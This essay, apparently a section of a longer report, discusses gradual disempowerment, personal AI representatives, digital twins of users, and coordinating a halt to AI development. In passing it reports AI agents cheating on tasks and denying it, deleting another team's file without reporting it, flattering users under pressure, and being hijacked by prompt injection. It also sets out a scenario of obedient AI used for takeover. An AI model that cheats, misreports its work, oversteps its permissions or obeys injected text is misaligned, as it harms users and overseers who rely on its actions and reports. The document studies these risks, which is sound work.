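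Kulveit and colleagues also expect the pressures to spread. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion, which weakens the governments that might have protected workers. *Gradual Disempowerment* is about whole societies, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar process in the ordinary use of AI agents. Each decision to let an agent replace human judgment can look reasonable and remain well controlled, yet people still lose influence overall. A company assessing its risks will hardly notice, because it loses no money when people lose dignity or control over their lives.

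Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a plausible concrete plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. Their proposed remedies include AI delegates that would advocate for people "with high fidelity" and be better able to keep up with the competition that is replacing them. This is consistent with their doubts, because a delegate could help protect its user from unfair losses without being able to stop the wider trend.

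### A representative for every person

Greenblatt thinks delegates could do much more than this. He makes the case in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, a post he wrote in about an hour and a half. (The "intelligence curse" is the related worry that powerful people and institutions will stop looking after everyone else once they no longer need their labour.) He argues that most of the concerns would be resolved if everyone had an AI representative that was both aligned with them and competitive with other people's AI, provided this happened before people lost their power.

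The representatives would do this partly by copying whatever works for others, which Greenblatt calls strategy stealing. If a large fund makes money from automated factories, a representative can invest its user's savings in them too. As long as both investments grow at the same rate, the user's share of the total doesn't fall, even if the user never works again. Representatives would also watch for signs that their users were about to lose control of something, such as a company that no longer answers to its shareholders or a democracy that will soon stop answering to its voters. Unless told not to, they would point out when a user seemed to be making a mistake by the user's own standards.

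Strategy stealing works only if small investors can do what large ones do. A commenter on Kulveit's reply doubts that they can, because many ways of making money work better for people who already have a lot of it. Suppose two people have the same AI, but one has a large fortune that grows by 20 per cent a year and the other has a small one that grows by 10 per cent. After twenty years, the ratio of the large fortune to the small one will be nearly six times what it was at the start. Good investment advice also doesn't help people who have no savings to invest.

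To make such representatives available, Greenblatt would require AI companies to let outside firms retrain their models in depth, perhaps by storing each model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) with secure third parties. The outside firms would compete to offer the version most faithful to its users, and the AI companies would still earn money by selling access. He would keep restrictions against uses such as making biological weapons, so the representatives would not obey their users in everything. A reader objected that developers already train their models to be helpful, and that allowing firms to retrain public models doesn't address the better models a company keeps for itself. Greenblatt would address the second problem by pressing companies to release new models more often.

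Greenblatt isn't sure all this could happen in time. He thinks good advisors could plausibly arrive only after much of the disempowerment had happened, though he thinks people could make them arrive sooner. He also doesn't think gradual disempowerment is the most important danger. He doubts it would disempower everyone, and thinks misaligned AI is more likely to do so.

### The reply from Kulveit

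In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit (2025) asks readers to imagine that individuals have 60 per cent of the world's agency, corporations 20 per cent and states 20 per cent. Agency here means roughly the capacity to pursue and achieve goals, and the figures are illustrative. If every person then gets an aligned assistant, do corporations and states get assistants too?

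If companies and governments don't have assistants, people gain a great deal of power at their expense. But then someone has to explain why companies spending enormous sums on AI would build assistants for everyone except themselves. If companies and governments do have assistants, the assistants will probably differ in ability. Every citizen might have one that meets some minimum standard, but a person or organization that pays for more computation will have a far more powerful one.

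Some arithmetic helps here. Suppose assistants multiply the power of individuals by *a* and the power of institutions by *b*. The share that individuals hold, as a percentage, is then

100 × 60*a* / (60*a* + 40*b*).

If assistants make individuals three times as powerful and institutions have no assistants (*a* = 3, *b* = 1), individuals hold 82 per cent. If everyone becomes three times as powerful, individuals hold 60 per cent, as before. If individuals become three times as powerful but institutions become twelve times as powerful, individuals hold only 27 per cent, so they have less say in what happens even though they can do three times as much as before. Only the ratio matters, and individuals lose their majority once *b* is more than one and a half times *a*. However, the formula treats people and institutions as rivals, which they often aren't. For example, a pensioner who owns shares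 in a company may be glad that it has a good assistant.

Someone who sues a large company today already faces a better legal team, but Kulveit argues that AI assistants would increase the disadvantage. The company's lawyers still think with human brains, and if the company can do no better than its cleverest lawyer, an unusually clever opponent has a chance. Once both sides rely on assistants, the company can pay to run a much stronger model for much longer, and Kulveit would expect the side with the cheaper assistant to lose.

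Companies also have more to gain than individuals from moving their thinking to AI. As Kulveit puts it, "it is easier to upload Google, than to upload you". A company has to spread its thinking over many employees, who misunderstand each other, lose information and hold up decisions, while a person's brain is already good at running that person.

How much a stronger model gains will depend on what the two sides are doing. Kulveit admits that the size of the advantage is unclear and wants a theory of bargaining between parties of unequal intelligence. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that weaker agents predictably lose out in negotiations. *Experiments with assistants that act for different people* examines that evidence. But a weak negotiator can limit the damage if its user has a good alternative. Suppose a woman selling her car already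 has an offer of $6,000. If her assistant remembers the offer and refuses anything lower, a cleverer assistant can't get the car for less without deceiving or manipulating it. A worker whom a company can replace with software may have no other offer, in which case the right to refuse does little to protect him.

Suppose a law limits companies to the same models as everyone else, but lets them run more copies. Kulveit thinks companies would still have an advantage, because a company can design its assistants to share information and work towards the same goal. Assistants that serve different people have different goals, so they still face a collective action problem. A company running ten copies can accept a proposed settlement with one decision, but if ten residents' assistants each have an independent 90 per cent chance of accepting it, the chance that all ten accept is only about 35 per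 cent.

A commenter on Kulveit's essay replies that personal representatives could coordinate much better than human negotiators do, at least if their users shared the same values. That seems right for neighbours who all want cleaner air, but less so once they have to decide who pays for it. Companies are also less united than Kulveit suggests. If two departments are competing for the same budget, each manager may want an assistant that argues for their own department, even if that isn't best for the company.

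People can lose power to each other's assistants as well as to institutions. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) found that a well-meaning assistant in a simple simulated world often took options away from a bystander while helping its user. Another commenter on Kulveit's essay expects wealthy people to buy more and faster assistants, and less cautious people to supervise theirs less, which would give the advantage to those who started out powerful and acted recklessly.

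Kulveit still wants people to have representatives, because they help at the margin and a world in which only companies and states had them would be worse. But more is needed, and Kulveit's best guess is "something like a state, aligned with empowering its citizens". (*Would such coordination be legitimate?* discusses what such institutions might look like.) Kulveit has another doubt that better bargaining wouldn't remove. People get many of their preferences from the culture around them. If AI increasingly produces that culture, people may come to want things that are bad for them, and a perfectly loyal assistant will help them get those things.

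### Help that comes too late

Readers of Greenblatt's post raised more practical problems. One argued that representatives would never be able to help the people who most needed them. Early on, the quality of the help depends on the user's skill, so an ordinary worker with little spare attention faces the legal teams of large corporations and government departments, which have similar AI and get more out of it. Later, AI becomes so good that the user's skill no longer matters. By then it can also do the worker's job, and the worker has already lost the power that the representative was supposed to protect.

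This argument assumes that AI becomes good enough to advise an unskilled person at about the time it becomes good enough to replace one. The two could be years apart. An assistant doesn't need to be able to nurse or run a hospital to warn a nurse that a new contract would let her employer cut her pension. But nobody knows how long that gap would last, and the employer's lawyers would be using AI throughout it.

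The same reader asked who would provide the service. Some central system would have to train billions of loyal representatives and pay to run them, including for people who no longer earned anything. A government might then reasonably ask that the representatives be loyal to its laws first, and later change those laws. Another reader replied that powerful people do not act as one group. Donald Trump and the Silicon Valley accelerationists, who want faster AI development, had little standing in many circles a few years earlier, and even in power they need support from very different groups to pass a law. If several such groups had strong AI, some would try to corrupt the system of representatives and others would defend it. This makes total capture of the system seem less likely, though it is unclear which side would win.

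Even a loyal assistant may have little to bargain with on its user's behalf. The first reader asked what it should do for a labourer whom robots completely outclass. The labourer has nothing to trade, unlike Krier's poor farmer, who had a right to clean air to sell. The reader asked sarcastically whether the AI would organise people to march on data centres and politicians' homes.

Duvenaud doubts that the labourer could do enough by voting or protesting. He told Wiblin that politicians would keep promising to slow automation and keep humans in charge, but would find once in office that competition prevented them from doing either. Protest could also make things worse. A state can tolerate roadblocks when most people have to be at work in the morning, but he expects that if 30 or 40 per cent of citizens had nothing else to do, the state would either restrict their freedom to protest or collapse.

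People may also ignore good advice. Governments have had detailed scientific warnings about climate change for decades and still do less than the warnings call for. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay mostly sceptical of the danger, describes how this could happen with AI. In its scenario, people who profit from handing over control would rather not hear that they are squandering the future, so they choose AI systems that play the danger down. Some providers still offer truthful systems, but most people take those systems' warnings as an attack on their status. The minority who listen use AI more cautiously, so their share of the economy shrinks.

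### Obedient AI in many hands

Some people worry more about personal alignment succeeding than about it failing. They assume that the first very powerful AI systems will obey the people who run the projects, partly because those people like power and partly because obedience is easier to build than a concern for all of humanity. The first owners may have no safe way to stop others from building such systems, or may not dare to try. More and more people would then control an AI that can improve itself, and eventually one of them would tell it to hide, build its own factories, develop new weapons and take over.

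If the first to attack usually wins, the owners of AI systems face a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players. Suppose each owner has a 1 per cent chance per year of launching a successful attack, independently of the others. With five owners, the chance of at least one attack within ten years is about 40 per cent. With fifty owners, it is over 99 per cent. The 1 per cent is invented, but any fixed risk per owner grows in a similar way with more owners and more years. The figures would be the same even if every AI system were perfectly aligned with its owner.

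There is some tension in this argument, because if a surprise attack could defeat everyone else, the first owner could presumably have used the same advantage to stop the others from building their own systems. The usual reply is that stopping them might be possible but would kill many people, and that cautious owners would delay until it would kill even more. Others doubt that attackers would have so great an advantage outside a few areas, such as biological weapons. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and deterrence has so far prevented a nuclear war. But deterrence depends on knowing whom to retaliate against, and an attacker who prepared in secret might leave nobody able to retaliate.

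Better advice might also help. If treating the situation as a race to attack first would clearly end in disaster, and a cooperative alternative existed, every owner's AI could point this out. A small group of owners with similar values might then agree to prevent anyone from building more such systems, and share the benefits of their own widely enough to win other governments' support. A coalition of people with loyal AI would then have halted development, much as the LessWrong commenter proposes, but at a later and more dangerous stage.

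### How far the objections reach a plan for key people

The lack of bargaining resources hardly matters for the commenter's key people, because the head of a leading AI company can offer its rivals a halt to its own work. Timing is also less of a problem, because an AI could probably find out discreetly who else would stop, and on what terms, long before it could replace most workers. These people already have skilled staff, so their assistants don't have to make up for a lack of expertise. An early halt would also help with the wider problem, because most people would still have jobs and therefore some of the power that Greenblatt wants representatives to protect. But it would not end gradual disempowerment, because companies could continue to replace people with the AI that already existed.

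Small groups also coordinate more easily. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the dominant states. If alignment works, they can have truthful assistants that warn them of a coming catastrophe, and they will deal with each other repeatedly. The essay suggests they would have little reason to compete so fiercely that they all lost power. This favors a halt, unless one company expects to win permanently.

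The same essay includes a guess that a world in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power in a few people's hands. This is a problem for the plan, because those few people would be much the same as the key people the commenter wants to recruit. If a chief executive expects to be among them, a loyal assistant can't offer a selfish reason to stop developing dangerous AI. It can if the danger is a superintelligence that nobody can control, because that would threaten the chief executive too. Personal assistants are therefore a more promising way to halt superintelligence than to prevent most people from gradually losing influence, unless the key people care a good deal about everybody else.

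Kulveit's objection about institutions still applies if the plan recruits their leaders, because leaders' power comes largely from their positions. Duvenaud gave Wiblin the example of English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution. They owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet most of the new wealth went to others. Kings who had once held absolute power ended up as figureheads. A chief executive who wants to sign a pledge could find that the board's assistant has already estimated the lost revenue and listed possible successors. The inequality between representatives that Kulveit describes would then exist within a single company.

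If a company pays for its chief executive's assistant and gives it access to internal documents, the assistant may well answer to the company rather than to the chief executive. An assistant loyal to the company could treat confidential talks with a rival about halting development as a betrayal and report them. Key people who want to explore a halt would need assistants that their employers don't control, and these would know less about the business. The company's own assistant might still be useful for the final agreement, because the company could authorise it to sign.

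The gap in computing power is probably smaller among key people than between a citizen and a large corporation, but it still exists. A minister may have the best assistant on the market and still be negotiating with a company that has a better one it hasn't released. Releasing models more often, as Greenblatt suggests, would narrow this gap. It would also give strong AI to more people, which is dangerous according to the argument about obedient AI.

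Some participants in this debate were open to using AI to arrange a halt. A reader of Greenblatt's post asked why neither he nor the earlier essays on disempowerment had given much thought to banning the development of certain kinds of AI. Someone replied that the main difficulty with a ban or a pause was giving the parties a reason to agree, rather than enforcement, which states have the power to carry out. The most likely good solution, they said, would involve AI that helps humans coordinate, so that kind of AI should come first. Kulveit also thinks it is important to advance AI's ability to coordinate ahead of its other abilities. Both positions are close to the commenter's, but neither shows that assistants loyal to separate people are the best way to do it.

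The danger of obedient AI in many hands depends most on whether a halt comes before or after assistants can improve themselves. For now, each new member of the coalition is another person who can help bring about a halt. Once assistants can improve themselves, each new member could also use one to attack, and every member has to trust all the others not to. Key people would therefore find it safer to negotiate a halt before then, but fewer of them may be convinced that early that they need one.

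## Can an assistant speak for its user?

An assistant that negotiates for someone needs fidelity, meaning it understands what its user wants, and loyalty, meaning it acts on that understanding. It can have either without the other. A perfect model of an executive's views would be just as useful to a rival who wanted to manipulate the executive, and a loyal assistant that misunderstands its user may work hard for something the user never wanted.

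### How a guardian angel would work

*Guardian Angels* contains an unusually detailed design for getting both. Gwern would take a model trained on as wide a range of writing as possible and train it further on everything one person has written, such as emails, chat logs and notes. To predict that person's text well, the model has to learn what they believe, what they like and what they would probably do.

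The training would continue for as long as the person used the system. Today's chatbots have frozen weights, so a user's corrections are lost when the conversation ends unless some note of them is kept. Gwern would revive dynamic evaluation, a standard technique of the 2010s in which a model keeps training on new text as it reads it. Mixing in a little old material keeps the model from forgetting its other skills. Gwern estimates that this would more than triple the cost of running the model, but expects falling prices to offset the increase quickly.

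Recording someone's daily life teaches a model slowly, because most days are alike. The guardian angel would therefore also ask questions, choosing the ones that would teach it most. The answer to a yes-or-no question provides one bit of information if the model gives yes and no equal probability, but only about 0.29 bits on average if it already gives yes a 95 per cent probability. Gwern already gets ordinary chatbots to do something similar. They draft many interview questions and write several possible answers to each, then pick a question to ask.

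The design also needs a way to tell when the model is unsure, so Gwern would train several models on the same person and compare their predictions. Suppose three models estimate the chance that their user would accept an invitation. If they give 92, 90 and 95 per cent, the system accepts, but if they give 90, 55 and 20, it asks the user and trains on the answer so that it needn't ask again. Gwern hopes the system would eventually ask only a few hard questions a day and make more than 99 per cent of decisions alone.

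Some theory supports this hope. A learner makes fewer mistakes if it can ask an expert what to do in the situations it actually gets into, and researchers have proved limits on how many it will make. But those proofs compare the learner with the best that a model of its kind could do, so they guarantee little if no such model can capture the person. Gwern also accepts that a guardian angel probably couldn't oversee millions of autonomous superintelligent systems. So far the design is only a plan. In the summer of 2026, Gwern was exploring a prototype based on about a gigabyte of Gwern's own writing, far more than most people could supply.

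### Twin or assistant

The LessWrong commenter feared that a twin like Maria's could become a rival, and having it ask her more questions doesn't obviously prevent this. Her old emails don't show what she would want if her interests conflicted with her twin's, because she had no twin when she wrote them. So the twin asks her, and she replies, "Put me first." If the twin learns by imitating Maria, it learns to say "Put me first" too. Its designers could train it to obey such replies instead, but then they would be building something much more like an assistant.

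The commenter's other objection was that making the copy "higher quality" hides most of the alignment problem. Imitation alone gives Maria emails about as good as her own. Gwern would improve on them by having the model spend longer brainstorming, criticising its drafts and revising them, with Maria approving the result. This could work well for essays because people can often recognise a better essay than they could have written. Her approval is less reassuring for a negotiating strategy whose effects will take two years to appear. A model that learns from her approval may also learn what she likes to hear.

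Gwern also has serious objections to the assistant persona. Developers train it to please an average user, although people's preferences differ a great deal. In tests Gwern cites, human judges disagreed as much as 35 per cent of the time even about simple summaries. The assistant is incurious about its user and tends to remember only a short list of facts, such as the user's home city. It is also vulnerable to prompt injection. It receives its user's instructions and a stranger's email as one stream of text, so a suitably worded email may get it to do what the stranger wants. Gwern speculates that a twin would be much harder to fool, because it would read the email as its user would, and its user has no reason to send passwords to a stranger.

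Readers on LessWrong doubted this. An attacker who can't give orders to the twin could pretend to be a source of information about the user's personality, or teach the twin a "better" way to reflect on its preferences. And because a guardian angel trains on what it reads, a successful trick might keep affecting it after the conversation ends.

It also matters to a coalition whether other people can check an assistant. Gwern thinks the only meaningful test of a guardian angel is whether its own user endorses its work over time. A rival executive can't run that test and mainly wants to know whether the assistant lies. Outsiders can test a widely used persona for lying, but a faithful twin of a dishonest executive would be dishonest too. This favours the commenter's side, at least for key people who have reason to distrust each other.

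The two designs can also be combined. An assistant can keep its shared character and consult a detailed written account of one user. Most of the experiments so far have tested something like this.

### How well models predict one person

In the best-known early study, from 2024, Park and colleagues collected information from about 1,000 people, including two-hour interviews, and used it to build an agent for each person (described in Ahn, Mao and Lee, *Item-Mean Surrogates*, 2026). On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, the agents reproduced people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports similar figures for Twin-2K-500, a dataset of more than 2,000 people who each answered over 500 questions. Digital twins based on it had an average accuracy of 72 per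 cent, which was 88 per cent of the accuracy people achieved when they answered again, implying that people's own accuracy was about 82 per cent.

A model can score highly by predicting what most people think, so these scores are only limited evidence that the models can predict an individual's views. If 90 out of 100 people think stealing is wrong, a model that predicts this answer for everybody is right 90 per cent of the time but wrong about all of the other ten.

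Ahn and colleagues therefore compared language models with a simple rule that always predicts the average answer. The rule did better in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale. They then looked only at how each person differed from the average. When people in Twin-2K-500 answered the same questions again, typically about four weeks later, 61 per cent of the variance in these differences was stable. The rest was noise that no model could have predicted. The language model explained about 5 per cent of the variance.

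Most of the stable differences between people were specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro. The model recovered about a tenth of these differences, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 per cent. By this measure, asking someone the question once was nearly six times as useful as giving a model a long record of their other answers.

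Longer descriptions of a person helped, but not much. Across 18 studies, the share of individual variation that GPT-4.1 explained rose from 0.1 per cent with no description to 2.2 per cent with demographic facts and 4.4 per cent with the full record of earlier surveys. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better, though stronger models have appeared since and may change this. A simple statistical method explained 9 per cent from the same records when it was also trained on other people's answers to the question, so the records contained more information about each person than the language models used.

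The way a model receives the information may be part of the problem. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) tested how well models predict whether particular people would buy a product at a given price. Replacing the full survey transcript with a learned summary raised accuracy from about 57 to 62 per cent, and from 56 to 63 per cent when measured against answers the same people gave on another occasion. This accuracy is still modest for yes-or-no choices.

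One of Ahn and colleagues' results seems to count against Gwern's proposal. Two models that researchers had trained further on human answers recovered less of the question-specific differences than the original models did. In one case, the amount recovered fell from 5.67 to 0.52 percentage points of the variance. The retrained models' predictions varied more from person to person, as real answers do, but they assigned the differences to the wrong people. However, the researchers trained each model on many participants together, whereas Gwern would train a separate model for each person and let it ask questions. No one has yet tested that approach on a comparable scale.

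On ten questions about which policies people supported, the model recovered about a quarter of the stable, question-specific differences in their answers, but it recovered less than one per cent on the other questions. Whether to halt dangerous AI development is also a policy question, so assistants may do better on it than the overall figures suggest.

Personality tests show the same pull towards the average. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) had models fill in personality questionnaires as particular people would, using text those people had written. Many of the predictions were close to what one would expect of people in general. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though a limited one.

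This could mislead the mediator described under *How assistants could turn private concern into joint action*. Take the earlier case of ten executives, five of whom would never stop while the other five would each stop only if at least six others did. Nobody would stop. Now suppose each assistant guesses its user's threshold, and every guess drifts to the group average. If we count "never" as needing ten others, that average is eight. The assistants then report that each executive needs eight others, and the mediator wrongly concludes that all ten would stop together. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* also found ideological biases and excessive rationality in its twins, which would tend to push all the guesses in the same direction. Agreement among assistants is good evidence of agreement among their users only if the users have been asked.

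### Thirty students and their agents

*Training AI to Govern for Us* (Hall, Fleming and Mayhew, 2026) describes a Stanford class that tested something closer to political representation. Thirty undergraduates first voted on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing that their answers would later serve as a test. In class, each student then explained their views to an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The system saved what they said in a file and added it to the model's instructions, without training the model further.

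The agents matched their students' votes 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. That is a weak baseline, because guessing that every student agreed with the majority would also beat 50 per cent on any proposal that didn't split the class evenly. But two agents matched all ten votes. If every agent had an independent 62 per cent chance of matching each vote, a class of thirty would produce two or more perfect scores only about 3 per cent of the time. So some agents had probably learned much more than others, or some students were much easier to predict.

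The two students with perfect scores had asked their agents to challenge them. One answered about twenty questions, noticed that they kept returning to subjects she had already covered, and asked for ten more that would be difficult and controversial for her. The other told his agent to argue with him and see whether he could defend his answers. This fits Gwern's emphasis on informative questions, though two students are a small sample.

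Knowing a student's views didn't ensure that an agent would vote for them. The following week, the agents debated and voted on three contested proposals, and the students could only watch. One agent voted against every one of its student's preferences. It gave no clear reason, and had found nobody to make a deal with, so it hadn't even sold her votes. Another switched sides on the proposal its student cared about most. She suspected that she had told it what she believed without telling it how strongly. Hall and colleagues conclude that a representative also needs to know what its user would trade away and what they would never give up, and few of the agents had been told. (*Experiments with assistants that act for different people* covers how agents treat each other.)

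### Flattery and cheating

An assistant that understands its user can still represent them poorly if it says whatever they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. *Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure* (Huang, 2026) tested for this in conversations of up to 25 turns, with one language model playing a stubborn user who argued with another. The simulated user either assumed something false or kept pressing an unethical request. All four commercial systems and all three versions of a small open model gave in more often as the conversation went on. Emotional appeals were most strongly associated with giving in.

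Some of the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and when they gave in, that reasoning often still contained the correct position, so ignorance doesn't explain the failure. This matters for a halt because an executive might tell an assistant every week, for years, that the company's safety team has everything under control. If the assistant objects at first but agrees within months, it is no longer useful as an adviser when the executive may need one.

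Personal training could make this worse. One LessWrong reader who had tried to fine-tune models to match their own behaviour found no way to tell a model that shared their goals from one that only flattered them. Another reported much less flattery after telling a model where they wanted to be challenged, but thought most people would find such instructions hard to write.

Cheating is a more direct failure of loyalty. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test runs 25 scenarios five times each. In one, the agent has to free up space in storage shared by several teams. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

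Cheating rates varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Gemini 4 Hydrogen also scored 17.0 per cent on a separate test of sycophancy. The seven models that cheated least were all from OpenAI and Anthropic. A key person who chooses carefully can therefore have an assistant that rarely cheats on tasks like these.

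Even an assistant that rarely cheats may cheat too often if it works all day. At a rate of 0.8 per cent per task, it has about an 80 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 200 tasks. In the talks before a pledge, it might ask only four of nine executives whether they would sign, then report that all nine had agreed. The user can't rely on questioning the assistant afterwards, either. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. A careful user would want independent records of what the assistant did, such as copies of the messages it sent.

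Users also complain about assistants doing more than they were asked. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving and classifies 43 per cent of them as overeagerness and 17 per cent as destructive actions. Nobody has verified the reports, and people rarely post about an agent that behaved well, so they don't show how common such faults are. In 41 per cent of cases there was no real damage. But an assistant asked to find out discreetly whether a rival was worried could do a lot of damage in one message if it offered the rival a deal instead.

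### A question the user has never faced

Most tests of how faithfully a model represents a person hide some of the person's answers and ask the model to predict them. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that success at this doesn't show how much future questioning of real people the model can replace. This limitation is especially serious for a halt to AI development, because many key people have never seriously considered on what terms they would stop, and so have no answer yet for a model to predict.

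Whether a user would agree to a halt also depends on the terms. Suppose an executive has four rivals, and each might or might not stop, which makes 16 combinations. If the halt could last six months or two years, with or without inspections, there are 64 possible agreements. The executive might accept nine of them. An assistant could ask about a few and infer the rest, but it would need to understand the executive's reasons. For example, an executive who insists on inspections because of a particular rival may not need them if that rival has already closed its data centres.

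The record of a person's past can be misleading too. An executive who is privately worried may keep that worry out of emails that a lawyer or journalist could one day read. A twin that learned from those emails would reproduce the enthusiasm in them and miss the worry. Comparing several models, as Gwern suggests, might not reveal the mistake, because models that learned from the same emails could all predict with high confidence that the executive wants development to continue.

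Even a correct prediction isn't consent. A LessWrong reader imagined an agent that deletes a project from its user's computer because it predicts, perhaps rightly, that the user will never finish it. The user still wanted to keep the project. Likewise, an assistant that correctly predicts its user would sign a pledge hasn't obtained a signature. (*Would such coordination be legitimate?* takes up who may commit whom.)

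Some arithmetic shows when an assistant should ask first. Let *c* be its confidence that it knows what the user wants, *L* the loss if it acts and is wrong, and *a* the cost of interrupting the user. Acting without asking loses (1 − *c*)*L* on average, so the assistant should ask whenever

(1 − *c*)*L* > *a*.

If an interruption costs $5 and booking the wrong flight costs $300, the assistant should ask unless it is more than 98.3 per cent sure. That threshold rises to 99.9999 per cent if an interruption costs a chief executive's company $1,000 and a mistaken pledge costs it $1 billion. No experiment has found fidelity anywhere near that level. Gwern's rule of asking when unsure therefore implies that the assistant should always leave the decision to join a halt to its user.

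The poor results on prediction therefore matter less than they first appear to, because the plan needs assistants that can find out what their users think and report it accurately, not ones that can vote for absent users. Assistants still have to represent their users accurately before the final decision, though. An assistant that wrongly believes its user would never accept inspections might turn down a promising offer in the first conversation without the user ever hearing about it. Users could guard against this by having the assistant report what it declined as well as what it accepted.

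The students at Stanford often discovered that they didn't know what they thought. Sometimes the agent proposed a principle that seemed right as soon as they saw it. One student's agent correctly guessed, without being told, that he cared about transparency and didn't want to restrict anyone. At other times, Hall and colleagues felt that they were letting Claude do the thinking. They recall Edmund Burke, who told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owed them his judgment and would betray them if he sacrificed it to their opinion. Burke's voters could read his speeches and vote him out at the next election, but an executive may find it hard to notice that an opinion came from the assistant.

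As one safeguard, the assistant can ask for the user's own view and record it before offering any argument. If the user later changes their mind, they can compare the two answers and see which argument persuaded them. A user who said in March that they would stop if two rivals did, but says in May that they would never stop, can check whether they learned something in between or were just tired of the subject.

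### When a person's wishes conflict or change

Such a record doesn't settle which answer the assistant should follow. One LessWrong reader gave the examples of losing a religious faith and ending a marriage, where a person may want help to stay at one time and help to leave at another. A guardian angel that keeps training on its user will follow these changes, including any caused by a bad week or a skilful manipulator. An assistant that relies on a written file may instead keep defending opinions its user gave up a year ago.

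Forethought sketches an AI coach that would help people separate what they want from what they think they should want. It would suggest small experiments and check in later, but leave the decision to the user. An executive might spend an afternoon planning the company's next year as though a halt had begun, and see whether they mainly felt relief. Forethought warns that closely related tools could constrain or manipulate people instead. It also accepts that people can make choices that they fully endorse but that are bad for the world, so a chief executive might end up more determined to race after reflecting.

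Asking more than once helps with ordinary inconsistency. In Ahn and colleagues' data, the stable share of the individual differences in a single answer was *r* = 0.61. The standard formula for the average of two answers is

2*r* / (1 + *r*),

which gives about 0.76. An assistant could therefore treat a user's willingness to stop as settled only after hearing it on two days some weeks apart. But the formula treats every change as noise. A user who read an alarming test result between the two conversations has a good reason to answer differently, and averaging the answers would be a mistake.

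Gwern wants a guardian angel to help its principal develop their ideals, but never to steer them in any way that doesn't derive from the principal. These aims can conflict. If an executive says, "Remind me about this when our model is ahead and I no longer want to stop," the reminder derives from the executive, even if it is unwelcome later. If the executive never asked for it, the same reminder is pressure from the assistant. It would therefore be sensible for assistants to ask early, while their users are calm, what sort of resistance they want later.

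Suppose the executive goes further and signs a conditional pledge in January. In June the company is ahead, and the executive orders the assistant to look for a way out of the pledge. If the assistant refuses, it enforces wishes the executive no longer holds, but if it obeys, the pledge is of little use to everyone who relied on it. This problem is much smaller if the pledge has its own inspectors and penalties, because the assistant can then give honest advice about the consequences of leaving while other people hold the executive to the promise.

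## Experiments with assistants that act for different people

Before anyone can sign a pledge to stop AI development, several assistants, each acting for a different person, have to agree on its terms. Researchers have watched assistants share computing budgets, order group meals, haggle over second-hand goods and draft joint statements. The stakes were small, but some of the assistants' failures would also ruin a pledge, and a few of the remedies would be easy to copy.

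### One assistant each, or one for everybody

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, asked whether people who share a limited resource do better with an agent each or with a coordinator, a single agent that serves them all. The separate agents could message each other in the main version of the experiment but not in another version. The users were scripts that sent an opening request and sometimes a few later messages. The study covered 77 scenarios and up to five models, usually with 20 runs of each scenario under each arrangement. The researchers are releasing 74 of the scenarios as a benchmark, MAMUBench.

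In one scenario, four researchers have jobs waiting to run overnight. Their shared budget is 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models produce), but the jobs need 288 million. Nadia's 40 tests will inform a product launch decision on Monday. Viktor wants ten runs for a paper, though the later ones add less. Omar's checks are routine, and Rosa writes that Friday would be fine for hers. Nadia's tests need 72 million tokens and each of Viktor's runs needs 5.4 million, so the budget would cover all her tests and five of his runs. Someone who read all four messages would probably choose a plan like this quickly, but each separate agent started with only one of them.

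In the second environment, programmers need fixes merged before a software release, and there isn't time to merge them all. In the third, urgent patients phone a fully booked clinic, and an agent that fits one in has to rebook a patient who had a routine appointment. The scores below for two Claude models are percentages of the best achievable result.

| Environment | Opus 5, an agent each | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, an agent each | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
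|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Software release | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| Clinic | 70.5 | 84.3 | 65.3 | 74.2 |

In the fourth environment, groups of 4, 8 or 16 people shared a food order, a restaurant reservation or a trip, and one person in the group made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did. It also did better when the request concerned safety, such as needing to eat early because of medication.

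In the clinic experiment, separate agents running on GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 92.8 per cent of the time when each patient gave all the facts in one call, but only 56.9 per cent of the time when the facts came in over two to five calls. The coordinator's success rate fell only from 96.8 to 92.6 per cent. Rival AI companies are closer to the second case, since each knows things about its own systems that the others don't.

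Being able to message each other didn't always help the agents. In the computing environment, they achieved almost nothing without messages (7 per cent for Opus 5). But in the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better without messages (81.0 per cent) than with them (69.5 per cent) in the runs that allow a direct comparison. They could still read and write shared patient notes, which may have been more useful to them than conversation.

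### Stalling, overriding and inventing

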